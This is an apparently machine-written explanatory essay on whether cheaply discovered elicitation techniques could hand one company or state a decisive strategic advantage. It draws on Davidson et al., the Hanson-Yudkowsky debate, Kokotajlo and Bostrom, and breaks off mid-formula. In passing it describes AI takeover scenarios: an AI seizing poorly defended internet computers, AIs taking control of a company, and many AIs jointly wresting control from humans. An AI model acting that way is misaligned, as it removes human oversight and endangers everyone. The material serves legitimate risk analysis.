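# Public elicitation techniques and the question of a decisive lead in AI

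## What elicitation techniques are, and what a decisive advantage would be

An elicitation technique is a way of getting better performance from a trained AI model without training a new one. It may be a sentence added to the user's question, a tool such as a web browser, or a program that runs the model many times and keeps the best result. Both the companies that build models and outsiders with access to those models find such techniques, often at little cost and often in public. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination if it chose to. One dispute about AI risk is whether a newly discovered technique could give a company or state such an advantage, and how much safer the world would be if it could not.

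### Getting more from a fixed model

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Their behaviour depends on their weights, billions of numbers that a training run adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training is expensive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power ("compute") used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Answering one person's questions with the finished model costs a tiny fraction of that. A fixed model is one whose weights stay the same while people change the techniques they apply to it.

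The best-known technique adds one sentence to the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave reasoning problems to an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family and put the words "Let's think step by step" where its answer would begin. The model then wrote out intermediate steps, and a second prompt containing those steps was used to get the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a collection of word problems that need several calculations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder collection. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 57.6%. The model's weights did not change. The added sentence made little difference to single-step arithmetic and did not improve results on tests of common sense.

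A jump is a large gain on a fixed model within a short time, caused by a new technique. An overhang is capability that existing models could already show if someone found the right technique. Kojima and colleagues took a similar view of their own result and urged researchers to explore what a model can already do before building new training data for it.

### Five kinds of technique

Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods of this sort under the name "post-training enhancements" and sorted them into five groups, which overlap a good deal.

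A language model can use tools for work it does badly alone. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translation system and a calendar. It beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Its translations barely improved, even with the translation system.

Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. It includes step-by-step prompting and the older practice of putting a few solved examples before the question.

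A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. By default, a language model takes in one piece of text and returns another, so it is poorly suited to long jobs that involve trial and error. AutoGPT, a scaffold that was the most popular new project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023, had GPT-4 repeatedly break a goal into sub-tasks, order them, store them and carry them out.

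Other methods choose among solutions. The simplest is majority voting, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. A more elaborate method uses a verifier, a copy of the model trained further to judge whether a solution is correct. The original model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem, the verifier rates them all, and the top-rated one becomes the final answer.

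The last group improves the data for fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a smaller dataset. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning an existing model on scientific papers, after fixing the cleaning software that used to strip out mathematical notation. Microsoft trained Orca, a small model, on detailed answers written by larger ones. That method cannot improve the largest models because it needs a better model to write the answers.

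Fine-tuning usually changes the weights, so these data methods are borderline cases of elicitation. The boundary is not sharp, since Toolformer needed fine-tuning before it could use its tools, and a verifier also has to be supplied. A prompt or a scaffold, by contrast, can work on a model that is unchanged since its release. Much recent progress comes from borderline methods. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training.

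### Measuring the gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement as the technique.

Suppose a technique raises a model's score on some test to p\*. Let C be the compute used to train that model, and let C′ be the compute needed to train a model of the same family that scores p\* without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If reaching p\* without the technique takes five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

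*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2023) describes LATS, a scaffold that borrows a search method from game-playing programs and treats a task as a branching tree of attempts. For programming problems, the model first writes its own tests, then drafts five solutions. The scaffold runs each solution against those tests and records the share passed. It then uses a formula to pick which branch to extend next, weighing branches that have done well against those it has hardly explored. When an attempt fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which the scaffold includes in later prompts. After at most eight rounds, the scaffold submits the draft with the highest value.

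Zhou and colleagues tried this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, solved 46.9% with step-by-step prompting and 83.8% with LATS. GPT-4 solved 80.1% with plain prompting. OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of either model, but common estimates were about 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. On those estimates, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than a model with ten times its training compute, so C′ must be larger than 10C and the gain exceeds 10. We don't know by how much, because nobody had a model that scored exactly 83.8% with plain prompting.

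The method required much more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. With five drafts in each of eight rounds and two model calls per draft, it made 80 calls, compared with one for plain prompting.

Davidson and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for techniques of every kind, among them these:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
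|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | step-by-step prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | about 10 times |
| Scaffolds | LATS | over 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | verifier with 100 candidates | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| Data | Minerva | about 5 on two easier tests, over 67 on two harder ones | about 10% | unchanged |

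Most of the gains in the paper were above 5 and many were above 20; Epoch AI's summary under the same title gives a typical range of 5 to 30. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, with Minerva a clear exception. Running costs ranged from unchanged to about 100 times higher in the paper's overview, but its own list includes a verifier for which they were 200 times higher. The paper's estimates exclude human labour. The figures are for GPT-4 and older models, so they are weak evidence of what a new technique would add to a model of 2026. They do explain why the paper raises the concern that a wide range of actors could improve frontier models, and why it suggests that developers leave a safety buffer for techniques not yet invented.

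The individual numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took every score from papers by other researchers, who had reason to pick tests that favored their own methods. For a second LATS result, on a question-answering test, they estimated a gain of about 400 by fitting a line to two data points, and called the estimate very uncertain. Their figure for step-by-step prompting relies on Google's largest PaLM model, which was undertrained for its size, so the comparison overstates the prompt's benefit. When they repeated the exercise with newer models, the gains were smaller.

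A number can also be high because extra training does little to improve results on the test in question, rather than because the technique does a lot. The largest gain in the survey, over 3,900, belongs to InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The gain was measured by how often people preferred the model's responses, which is what the fine-tuning aimed to improve. The same fine-tuning brought no gain on many ordinary language tests. No number can be given for a scaffold that lets a language model operate laboratory equipment, because no amount of training compute would let a bare model do that.

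Many of the gains are also narrow, such as a calculator's help with arithmetic. More training compute tends to help with nearly everything, so a technique with a gain of 10 on one test is usually worth less overall than ten times the training compute. One also can't safely multiply the gains of several techniques together. Davidson and colleagues suspected that stacking techniques on the same task brings diminishing returns, but they lacked the data to check.

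### What counts as a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a superiority, in technology and other respects, that would let a project to build advanced AI achieve "complete world domination" if it tried. An actor can therefore have the advantage and decline to use it. Later writers apply the term more widely. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, for instance, discusses the claim that AI could give such an advantage to a state superpower.

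Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the winner might have to be safe from any attack, present or future. Katja Grace (2014) observed in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, that an AI program could outperform all of humanity and still give nobody the advantage if many different parties controlled copies of it.

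Bostrom argued that whether a lead is decisive depends on its length and on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it, a transition he called the takeoff. In his example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. For the first nine months, progress depends mostly on outside effort. After that, the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and the rest of the takeoff takes three months. The leader finishes while its rival is still three months short of that turning point, so a six-month lead would be decisive. In the past technology races Bostrom looked at, the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years.

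A large lead is difficult to build and keep if followers can easily copy what put the leader ahead. Bostrom did not think this always holds, since a follower who falls too far behind may no longer be able to use the leader's discoveries.

"Lead" can mean two different things, and confusing them has already undermined one argument. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project might pull decisively ahead even if AI progress were gradual and shared among many, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that a 30-year lead over the rest of the world would have been enough to conquer it during the industrial era, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at the faster pace. He imagined that each project would use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets would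 advance fastest and its lead would grow.

He later withdrew this step in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In that model, the idea lead grows, which is the number of useful ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. The clock-time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, need not grow. If a project has 100 secret ideas and a rival has 10, the idea lead is 90. A rival that gains 30 ideas a year is then three years behind. If everything speeds up and the rival gains 300 a year, the same idea lead puts it less than four months behind.

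Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them widens, yet the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply even while the gap in metres grows a little. Published elicitation techniques help both projects, as the wind does, but a technique that its discoverer keeps secret adds to the idea lead.

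It is still unclear whether the clock-time lead or the idea lead determines who could dominate. Kokotajlo still believed that faster progress shortens the clock-time lead an actor needs, and that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. When a reader suggested that the idea lead might be the better measure, he answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was a bit makeshift.

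Optimists claim that new elicitation techniques will not put one actor far enough ahead of the others to dominate them. Pessimists claim that these techniques raise everyone's capabilities at once, including those of people who mean harm, and with little warning. Both claims can be true, because the first is about the gap between actors and the second is about the level they all reach. Many people may become able to do serious damage even if no one can dominate the rest.

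## The case that shared techniques give no one a decisive lead

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the optimists' argument in 2008, in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They disagreed about whether one AI project could improve its system so quickly that it took over the world before anyone caught up, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought this very unlikely. He argued that most of the value in innovation comes in many small pieces found by many people, so no team gets far ahead of the rest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published their blog posts and the transcript of a 2011 live debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

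### Hanson's case for small pieces

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help improve other tools and plans to keep its main improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. In Hanson's view, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this in real life. In 1962, Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse seen in public, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving their own tools. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have changed much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, he wrote, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

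He gave more general reasons in *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), a blog post written after the live debate. Research on economic and technical innovation attributes most value to many small innovations. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so a single discovery that improved all of it would be very unusual. Hanson added that new AI designs were mostly rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes came when computers became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. During the live debate, he compared a mind to a city. New York is powerful because many people there do many specific things, and few people would move to a better-designed city in the desert.

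Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the others. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks narrow it by letting rivals copy the leader, and shared standards make leaked information easier to use. The best competitor's lead over the second best is also usually smaller when there are more competitors. Farming and industry left competitors much more equal than some earlier breakthroughs had, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

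### The argument applied to elicitation techniques

Hanson was writing about the design of AI systems, years before anyone prompted a language model. For techniques that work on a fixed model, the argument goes like this:

1. Elicitation techniques are cheap to find. Many people look for them, so whoever finds one first is unlikely to be alone for long.
2. Techniques become known. Their discoverers publish them, employees leak them or take them to new jobs, and other people rediscover them.
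3. Once rivals know a technique, they can use it on their own models.
4. Rivals gain about as much from it as the discoverer did.
5. No technique is powerful enough to let its discoverer dominate everyone else before they catch up.
6. A jump therefore raises the whole field and does not put one actor decisively ahead.

This argument can hold even when jumps in capability are large. A technique that made every company's model far more capable overnight could still leave the companies in the same order. Bostrom likewise thought that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI.

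The argument requires techniques to spread quickly compared with the size of the gain. By a rough calculation, a rival that never learned a secret technique but increased its training compute fourfold every year would need about 14 months to match a compute-equivalent gain of 5, and about two and a half years to match a gain of 30. Epoch AI gave 5 to 30 as the typical range for older models. Both delays fall within the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive in a gradual takeoff. The calculation overstates the lead for most techniques, because their gains are narrow. If the rival learns the technique after a month, the size of the gain hardly matters. Much therefore depends on how well companies keep their secrets, and the leading labs now keep a good deal of their research private.

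The techniques described so far mostly fit Hanson's view of innovation. Step-by-step prompting helped with only some kinds of problem, and LATS combined several older ideas. But adding one sentence to a prompt more than quadrupled a score, so small inventions can bring large gains on particular tasks.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky believed that progress in AI might depend on a few insights, that each might bring a large gain, and that the gain might stay with the project that had the insight.

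In the live debate, Yudkowsky guessed that people would need "about ten more" insights before they could build something like a human mind, each about as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure that the number was neither one nor a thousand. Hanson objected that a single project could take over the world only if there were many powerful insights for it to find. Yudkowsky was not sure of that and thought one or two might be enough.

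His main evidence that an insight could be so powerful was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have almost the same brain areas, though some are larger in humans. Their ancestors separated only about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for many new mechanisms to evolve. Yet chimpanzees play almost no part in the human economy, so a modest change in design seems to have made an enormous difference.

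In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson attributed the same difference to culture. He argued that language let humans pass on insights and build on them, and that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. Chimpanzees could not copy humans, whereas latecomers to farming and industry could copy those ahead of them and still made large gains. If Hanson is right, the human example is weak evidence about what happens when competitors can copy an advance.

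Yudkowsky also expected sudden gains from resources that nobody was yet using well. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he wrote that computers had advanced far ahead of AI theory, so getting the theory right could bring "a huge, discontinuous jolt". This hardware overhang resembles the overhang in trained models that elicitation techniques draw on. He imagined an AI that improved itself very slowly until it took over poorly defended computers on the internet. With 10,000 times more computing power, it might improve only 10 times faster, but every later improvement would also run on the larger system. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could predict the speed of such a process mathematically, and he claimed only that it would be fast.

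For one project to benefit alone, its discoveries would also have to be hard for others to use, and Yudkowsky thought they would be. He argued that if two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", even if both run the same program. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble exchanging what they had learned. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design. By 2011 he was comparing AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members.

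Hanson replied that new technologies start out with a huge variety of designs and then settle on a common one. He wrote that people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share standards and build on one another's work.

Hanson turned out to be right about this. The leading language models are nearly all variants of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether a developer could buy a standard store of learned content and plug it into a new system. Developers can now do much the same thing by downloading an open-weight model. Prompts are even easier to share, since they are ordinary text. The transformer was arguably the kind of large insight that Yudkowsky expected, but Google published it, and a decisive lead would require such an insight to stay with one actor.

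Hanson was also wrong to call it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, since language models acquired most of their abilities in roughly that way. But they learned from human writing, so he was right that AI would need to inherit a great deal from human culture.

Secrecy came up only briefly. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and people noticed the AI after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". Kokotajlo later made secrecy the centre of his argument.

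### Hoarding during gradual progress

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected inventions to build on one another over decades or centuries, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky. Christiano said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted that forecast as the basis for his 2019 argument, but still put the chance that a single project would be able to dominate the world at 30% or more.

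A common argument is that no project can gain a decisive lead unless it innovates faster than the rest of the world combined. One reply is a model in which every project can use all public ideas as well as its own secrets. Suppose there are 1,000 published ideas, and the leader has 30 secrets while a rival has none. The leader can use 1,030 ideas and the rival 1,000. The project with the most secrets is therefore ahead, even if it produces only a small part of all new ideas, because it can also use whatever the others publish.

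The leader still has to keep its secrets for long enough. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and spying would speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak much less than an entire economy. He also doubted that financial pressure would force companies to sell their discoveries early. DeepMind, now Google's main AI lab, was then losing about a billion dollars a year and had never made a profit.

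Rivals might form a coalition and stop sharing what they know with the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would also be a project that could gain a decisive advantage itself.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The front-runner is a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales later cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, although a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50. He considered a 30-year lead decisive in that era. He thought, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. Only the part of the corrected range from 30 to 50 years reaches that threshold.

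### The step Kokotajlo retracted

The retracted claim was that the leader's advantage in time would grow as its hoard of ideas grew. Kokotajlo showed the error by adding to his model the assumption that a project with more ideas to use also discovers new ones faster.

In one version, every project keeps all its ideas secret. The number of ideas a project has, N, grows exponentially according to dN/dt = rN, where r is a constant. If the number doubles every year, and the leader starts with 200 ideas and the rival with 100, the rival is one year behind. Three years later, the leader has 1,600 ideas and the rival has 800. The lead in ideas has grown from 100 to 800, but the lead in clock time is still exactly one year.

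In the more realistic version, 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries. The clock-time lead is then roughly H/v, where H is the idea lead and v is the number of new ideas the rival can use each year. A lead of 30 ideas amounts to 3 years when the field finds 10 usable ideas a year, but only 0.3 years when it finds 100. The leader will have added some secrets by then, but 10 more would bring its lead to only 0.4 years.

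| New ideas the rival can use each year | Value of 30 secret ideas | Secret ideas needed to stay 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 |
| 100 | 0.3 years | 300 |

To keep its three-year lead, the leader would need ten times as many secrets. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo judged this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century. Being ahead does help a leader attract talent and investment, get more data from its users, and lobby for regulations that hold its competitors back, but he thought these effects would have to be very strong to make up for the faster pace. When a reader suggested that the mistake changed only the details, he replied that correcting it led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", that sharing progress more widely makes a decisive advantage less likely.

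This result supports optimists about elicitation techniques. Every published technique adds to v and leaves H unchanged, so a steady supply of public techniques shortens the time that any secret can keep its holder ahead.

### Which lead is decisive?

A shorter lead in calendar time is reassuring only if the lead required for domination stays the same length. Kokotajlo still held that the required lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up.

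Taken together, the two claims imply that the pace of discovery does not affect whether a lead is decisive. If the field finds 10 ideas a year and a decisive lead is 30 years, that lead is equivalent to 300 ideas. At 100 ideas a year, the field finds 300 ideas in 3 years, so the decisive lead falls to 3 years. A leader with 30 secrets is 3 years ahead at the slower pace and 0.3 years ahead at the faster one, which is a tenth of the necessary lead in both cases. In general, if domination takes K ideas, the leader has H secrets, and the field finds v ideas a year, then the necessary lead is K/v years and the actual lead is H/v years. The pace v cancels out, so the outcome depends on whether H is larger than K.

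Kokotajlo had accepted that the idea lead might be the better measure, and he hoped someone could find data showing that the number of years needed for a decisive advantage had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year. Without such data, the shrinking clock-time lead is weak evidence that nobody could dominate. Optimists can still argue that no one will collect enough secrets.

The number of secrets a leader can hold depends on how quickly they leak. One reader of the retraction pointed out that if leaks and spying speed up less than research does, a faster pace makes it easier to build a large stock of secrets. If every secret gets out after one year, the rival is never more than about a year behind. A leader that makes 10 discoveries a year then has about 10 secrets, but one that makes 500 a year has about 500, well over the 300 in the example. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be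 a factor but did not know whether it would outweigh the effect of a shrinking clock-time lead. He was comfortable predicting that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

The model also gives every idea equal weight, which revives the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Another reader distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, meaning overwhelming superiority in a single important capability. Elicitation techniques tend to produce narrow gains, so a tall advantage is the more natural worry. A secret scaffold that made a model vastly better at breaking into computers could matter more than hundreds of minor tricks. Optimists would have to show that such a technique is unlikely, or that others would soon have it too.

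### States and dominant companies

Kokotajlo's retraction left two important exceptions. One came from Christiano, a gradualist, who agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily". He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think it plausible for smaller entities such as companies.

Kokotajlo answered that small groups have often gained control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war, with better technology than anyone had used for that purpose before. In most versions of this scenario, AIs that the company had built or bought had already taken control of the company.

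The other exception was the company with about 30% of the relevant research. Kokotajlo gave no calculation, but the model shows why the share matters. If the field finds 100 ideas a year and everyone except the leader publishes, a leader that finds 10 of them each year has 30 secrets after three years. The rival gains 90 ideas a year, so it is four months behind. A leader that finds 30 a year has 90 secrets after three years, while the rival gains only 70 ideas a year and is more than 15 months behind. Tripling the leader's share almost quadruples its lead because the rival also has fewer published ideas to use.

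No company is likely to dominate the search for prompts and scaffolds while anyone with access to a model can join in. But if a company kept its strongest model to itself, outsiders could not experiment on it, and only the company could find techniques specific to that model.

By the time of the retraction, Kokotajlo had become less interested in decisive advantages and more concerned about points of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a bad outcome. At that point, he thought the most plausible disaster was that many powerful AI systems would join together and take control from humans. This could happen even if no company or state were far ahead of the others.

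## The case that shared techniques are dangerous even if no one leads

Pessimists can argue that a new technique is dangerous even if it puts no one ahead. Davidson and colleagues argued that cheap techniques let many people make an existing model more dangerous than its developer believed. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that shared discoveries bring the leading developers so close together that none can be careful without risking falling behind.

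### Few can train a frontier model, but many can improve one

Only a few organisations can pay to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Fine-tuning one is far cheaper. In some of the cases Davidson and colleagues surveyed, it cost less than 0.01% as much as the original training. For a model like GPT-4, 0.01% would be about $5,000. A new prompt or scaffold needs no training. Many more people can therefore extend a frontier model's abilities than can build one, and they may do it in ways nobody expected.

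Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it cannot do anything very dangerous, and releases it. A year later, someone publishes a scaffold that lets the same model carry out much longer tasks. The old test results no longer show what people can do with the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended that developers run such tests with the best techniques available and treat the results as a lower bound on what the model might later do.

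The developer's options afterwards depend on how it released the model. If customers use the model on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor inputs and outputs, switch off features, or limit how often customers use it. Davidson and colleagues thought that such monitoring might reduce the need for a safety buffer. Monitoring does not work for an open-weight model, because other people already have copies.

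A technique can make a model more dangerous by improving its general capabilities or by adding one dangerous skill. For example, a general-purpose agent from 2023 looked up a person on the internet and drafted a fraudulent email tailored to them, although it made several critical mistakes. In a case of the second kind, a team connected a language model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals, and Davidson and colleagues warned that further work like this could become useful for making weapons.

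The same argument creates a problem for regulators. Some proposals would have governments track large collections of AI chips so they could spot frontier training runs and apply rules to them. This tracking would miss a $5,000 fine-tuning run or a scaffold that someone wrote on a laptop. Davidson and colleagues wanted governance to cover training, techniques applied after training, and the use of models.

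The survey has stronger evidence on how cheaply people can use these techniques than on who discovers them. It leaves open which actors made the discoveries and what resources they needed. Several of the techniques it covers, including Google's Minerva and OpenAI's InstructGPT, came from large companies. That does little to weaken the worry about misuse, because a technique that Google publishes is available to anyone who reads about it. But it suggests that the largest gains may not come from hobbyists.

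Running costs also limit what small actors can do. AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs, came in several sizes. A version with 300 million weights that wrote a million candidate programs for each problem did better than one with about 9 billion weights that wrote a thousand. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100 from the extra candidates. A company with millions of users could hardly pay for that many attempts at every request, but someone who needed a single dangerous result might be willing to.

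### How sharing takes away the time for safety

By openness, Bostrom meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. When he wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI work at conferences. He was discussing AI research in general, not prompts, but his argument applies to any discovery that rivals can use once they know about it. The journal version, Bostrom (2017), has the same conclusions.

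He judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that AI makes powerful to use it for the common good.

If every developer can use the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom's main worry was how this affects a leader who wants to slow down. He imagined a safety method that takes another six months to design and test, and that developers can't start on until the rest of the system works. In a tight race, a leader who did this work might lose the lead to someone less careful.

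A shorter lead makes domination less likely, but it also makes a pause harder. In the earlier example, the same 30 secrets gave the leader a three-year lead in a slow field and a lead of less than four months in a fast one. The leader in the slow field could spend six months on safety and stay well in front, but the leader in the fast field would lose its position if it paused for that long.

Bostrom added that a larger pool of competitors is more likely to include at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. He gave no numbers, but the effect can be large. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one is rises from 19% with two developers to 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Agreement also becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

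Some safety measures reduce a system's performance rather than delaying its release. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A company using a scaffold might have a person approve every action, which would lose much of the speed that made the scaffold useful. A developer with a comfortable lead could accept lower performance until someone found a better method, and could negotiate with its rivals in the meantime. Without that margin, it would have to drop the safeguard or let a rival overtake it.

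Openness may also speed up AI research as a whole. Bostrom expected safety research to be fairly open anyway, so more openness would help other AI research more than safety research and leave less time to prepare. He thought this effect was weaker, because a little more openness would not change the pace of progress much.

He also saw benefits in openness. Outsiders can find problems that a team has overlooked, and he thought this would help safety more than performance, because people fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race also have less reason to put speed before safety.

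Bostrom tentatively judged that a closer race would, on balance, increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He still considered openness about safety methods clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also thought that openness does less harm early on, because a discovery made long before the critical stage would probably spread by then even if it were not published. But a developer that can stop publishing at that stage has not really committed to sharing.

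How much weight to give all this depends partly on values. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might prefer a close race, which makes it more likely that many of them will get some share of the benefits.

### Who can win when one idea is missing

Openness also makes a single developer less likely to capture most of the benefits of AI, which Bostrom considered an advantage. He cited Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who had argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. If everyone has the algorithms, influence depends more on compute, which would tend to favour those who already have wealth and power, including governments. Bostrom thought one company was less likely to control most of the world's computing power than to make a critical breakthrough that others lacked.

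He made an exception for a world that has plenty of hardware and is missing only a single idea. He argued that openness then makes it more likely that a small group will capture the future. He supported this in a footnote with a short model that he called too simple to be realistic.

Suppose building an advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds each idea at an average rate of r per year. Within y years, a lone researcher has probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding any particular idea and p^k of finding them all. A group of n researchers who pool their work finds each idea n times as fast, so it has probability q = 1 − e^(−rny) of finding any particular idea and q^k of finding them all. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

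If ry = 0.1 and the group has ten members, p is about 0.095 and q is about 0.632, so the group is 6.64 times as likely to find any one idea. If five ideas are necessary, the group is 6.64⁵, or about 13,000, times as likely to find them all. If four of the five are already public, only one remains to be found, and the group is just 6.64 times as likely to succeed.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage | Expected successes among 100 lone researchers |
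|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008% | 10% | about 13,000 times | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 290 times | 0.09 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | about 6.6 times | 9.5 |

The last column shows how the number of possible winners changes. When nothing is public, 100 people working alone have almost no chance between them, so the group has no serious competition. When only one idea is missing, nine or ten of them will find it in the same period, on average. Together they also search ten times as fast as the group, so one of them will find it before the group does about 91% of the time.

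The search for elicitation techniques can be open to many people, because the expensive part, training, is already done, and anyone can download an open-weight model and rent compute to run it. If one more technique would make such a model dangerous, a large lab is not much more likely to find it than everyone else, and avoiding harm would require a great many people to refrain from using it.

But to dominate others, whoever finds the idea first also needs the hardware to use it on a large scale, and has to stay ahead while others look for the same idea. In the example, the group and the 100 lone researchers together find the missing idea about 11 times per period. If the period is a year, the second finder comes about five weeks after the first. The model therefore supports the fear that many people will get a dangerous technique more than the fear that one of them will keep it to themselves.

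Another weakness is that a single missing idea will rarely change everything if progress comes in many small pieces, as Hanson believes. With three ideas missing instead of one, a lone researcher's chance falls from 9.5% to less than 0.1%, and large groups regain most of their advantage.

### What rivals know about each other

Publishing a technique often reveals how capable its discoverer is. Bostrom noted that in one simple race model he had co-written, this transparency makes a disaster more likely even if the information doesn't help anyone build AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general model, in which transparency can also make a race safer. An earlier draft published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park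 and Trager, 2022), deals with AI more directly.

In the model, two states race to build a powerful technology. Each has a random capability x between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

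A state values its own successful win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a successful win by its rival at 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. If η is 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Luck plays a part as well. State i beats state j with probability

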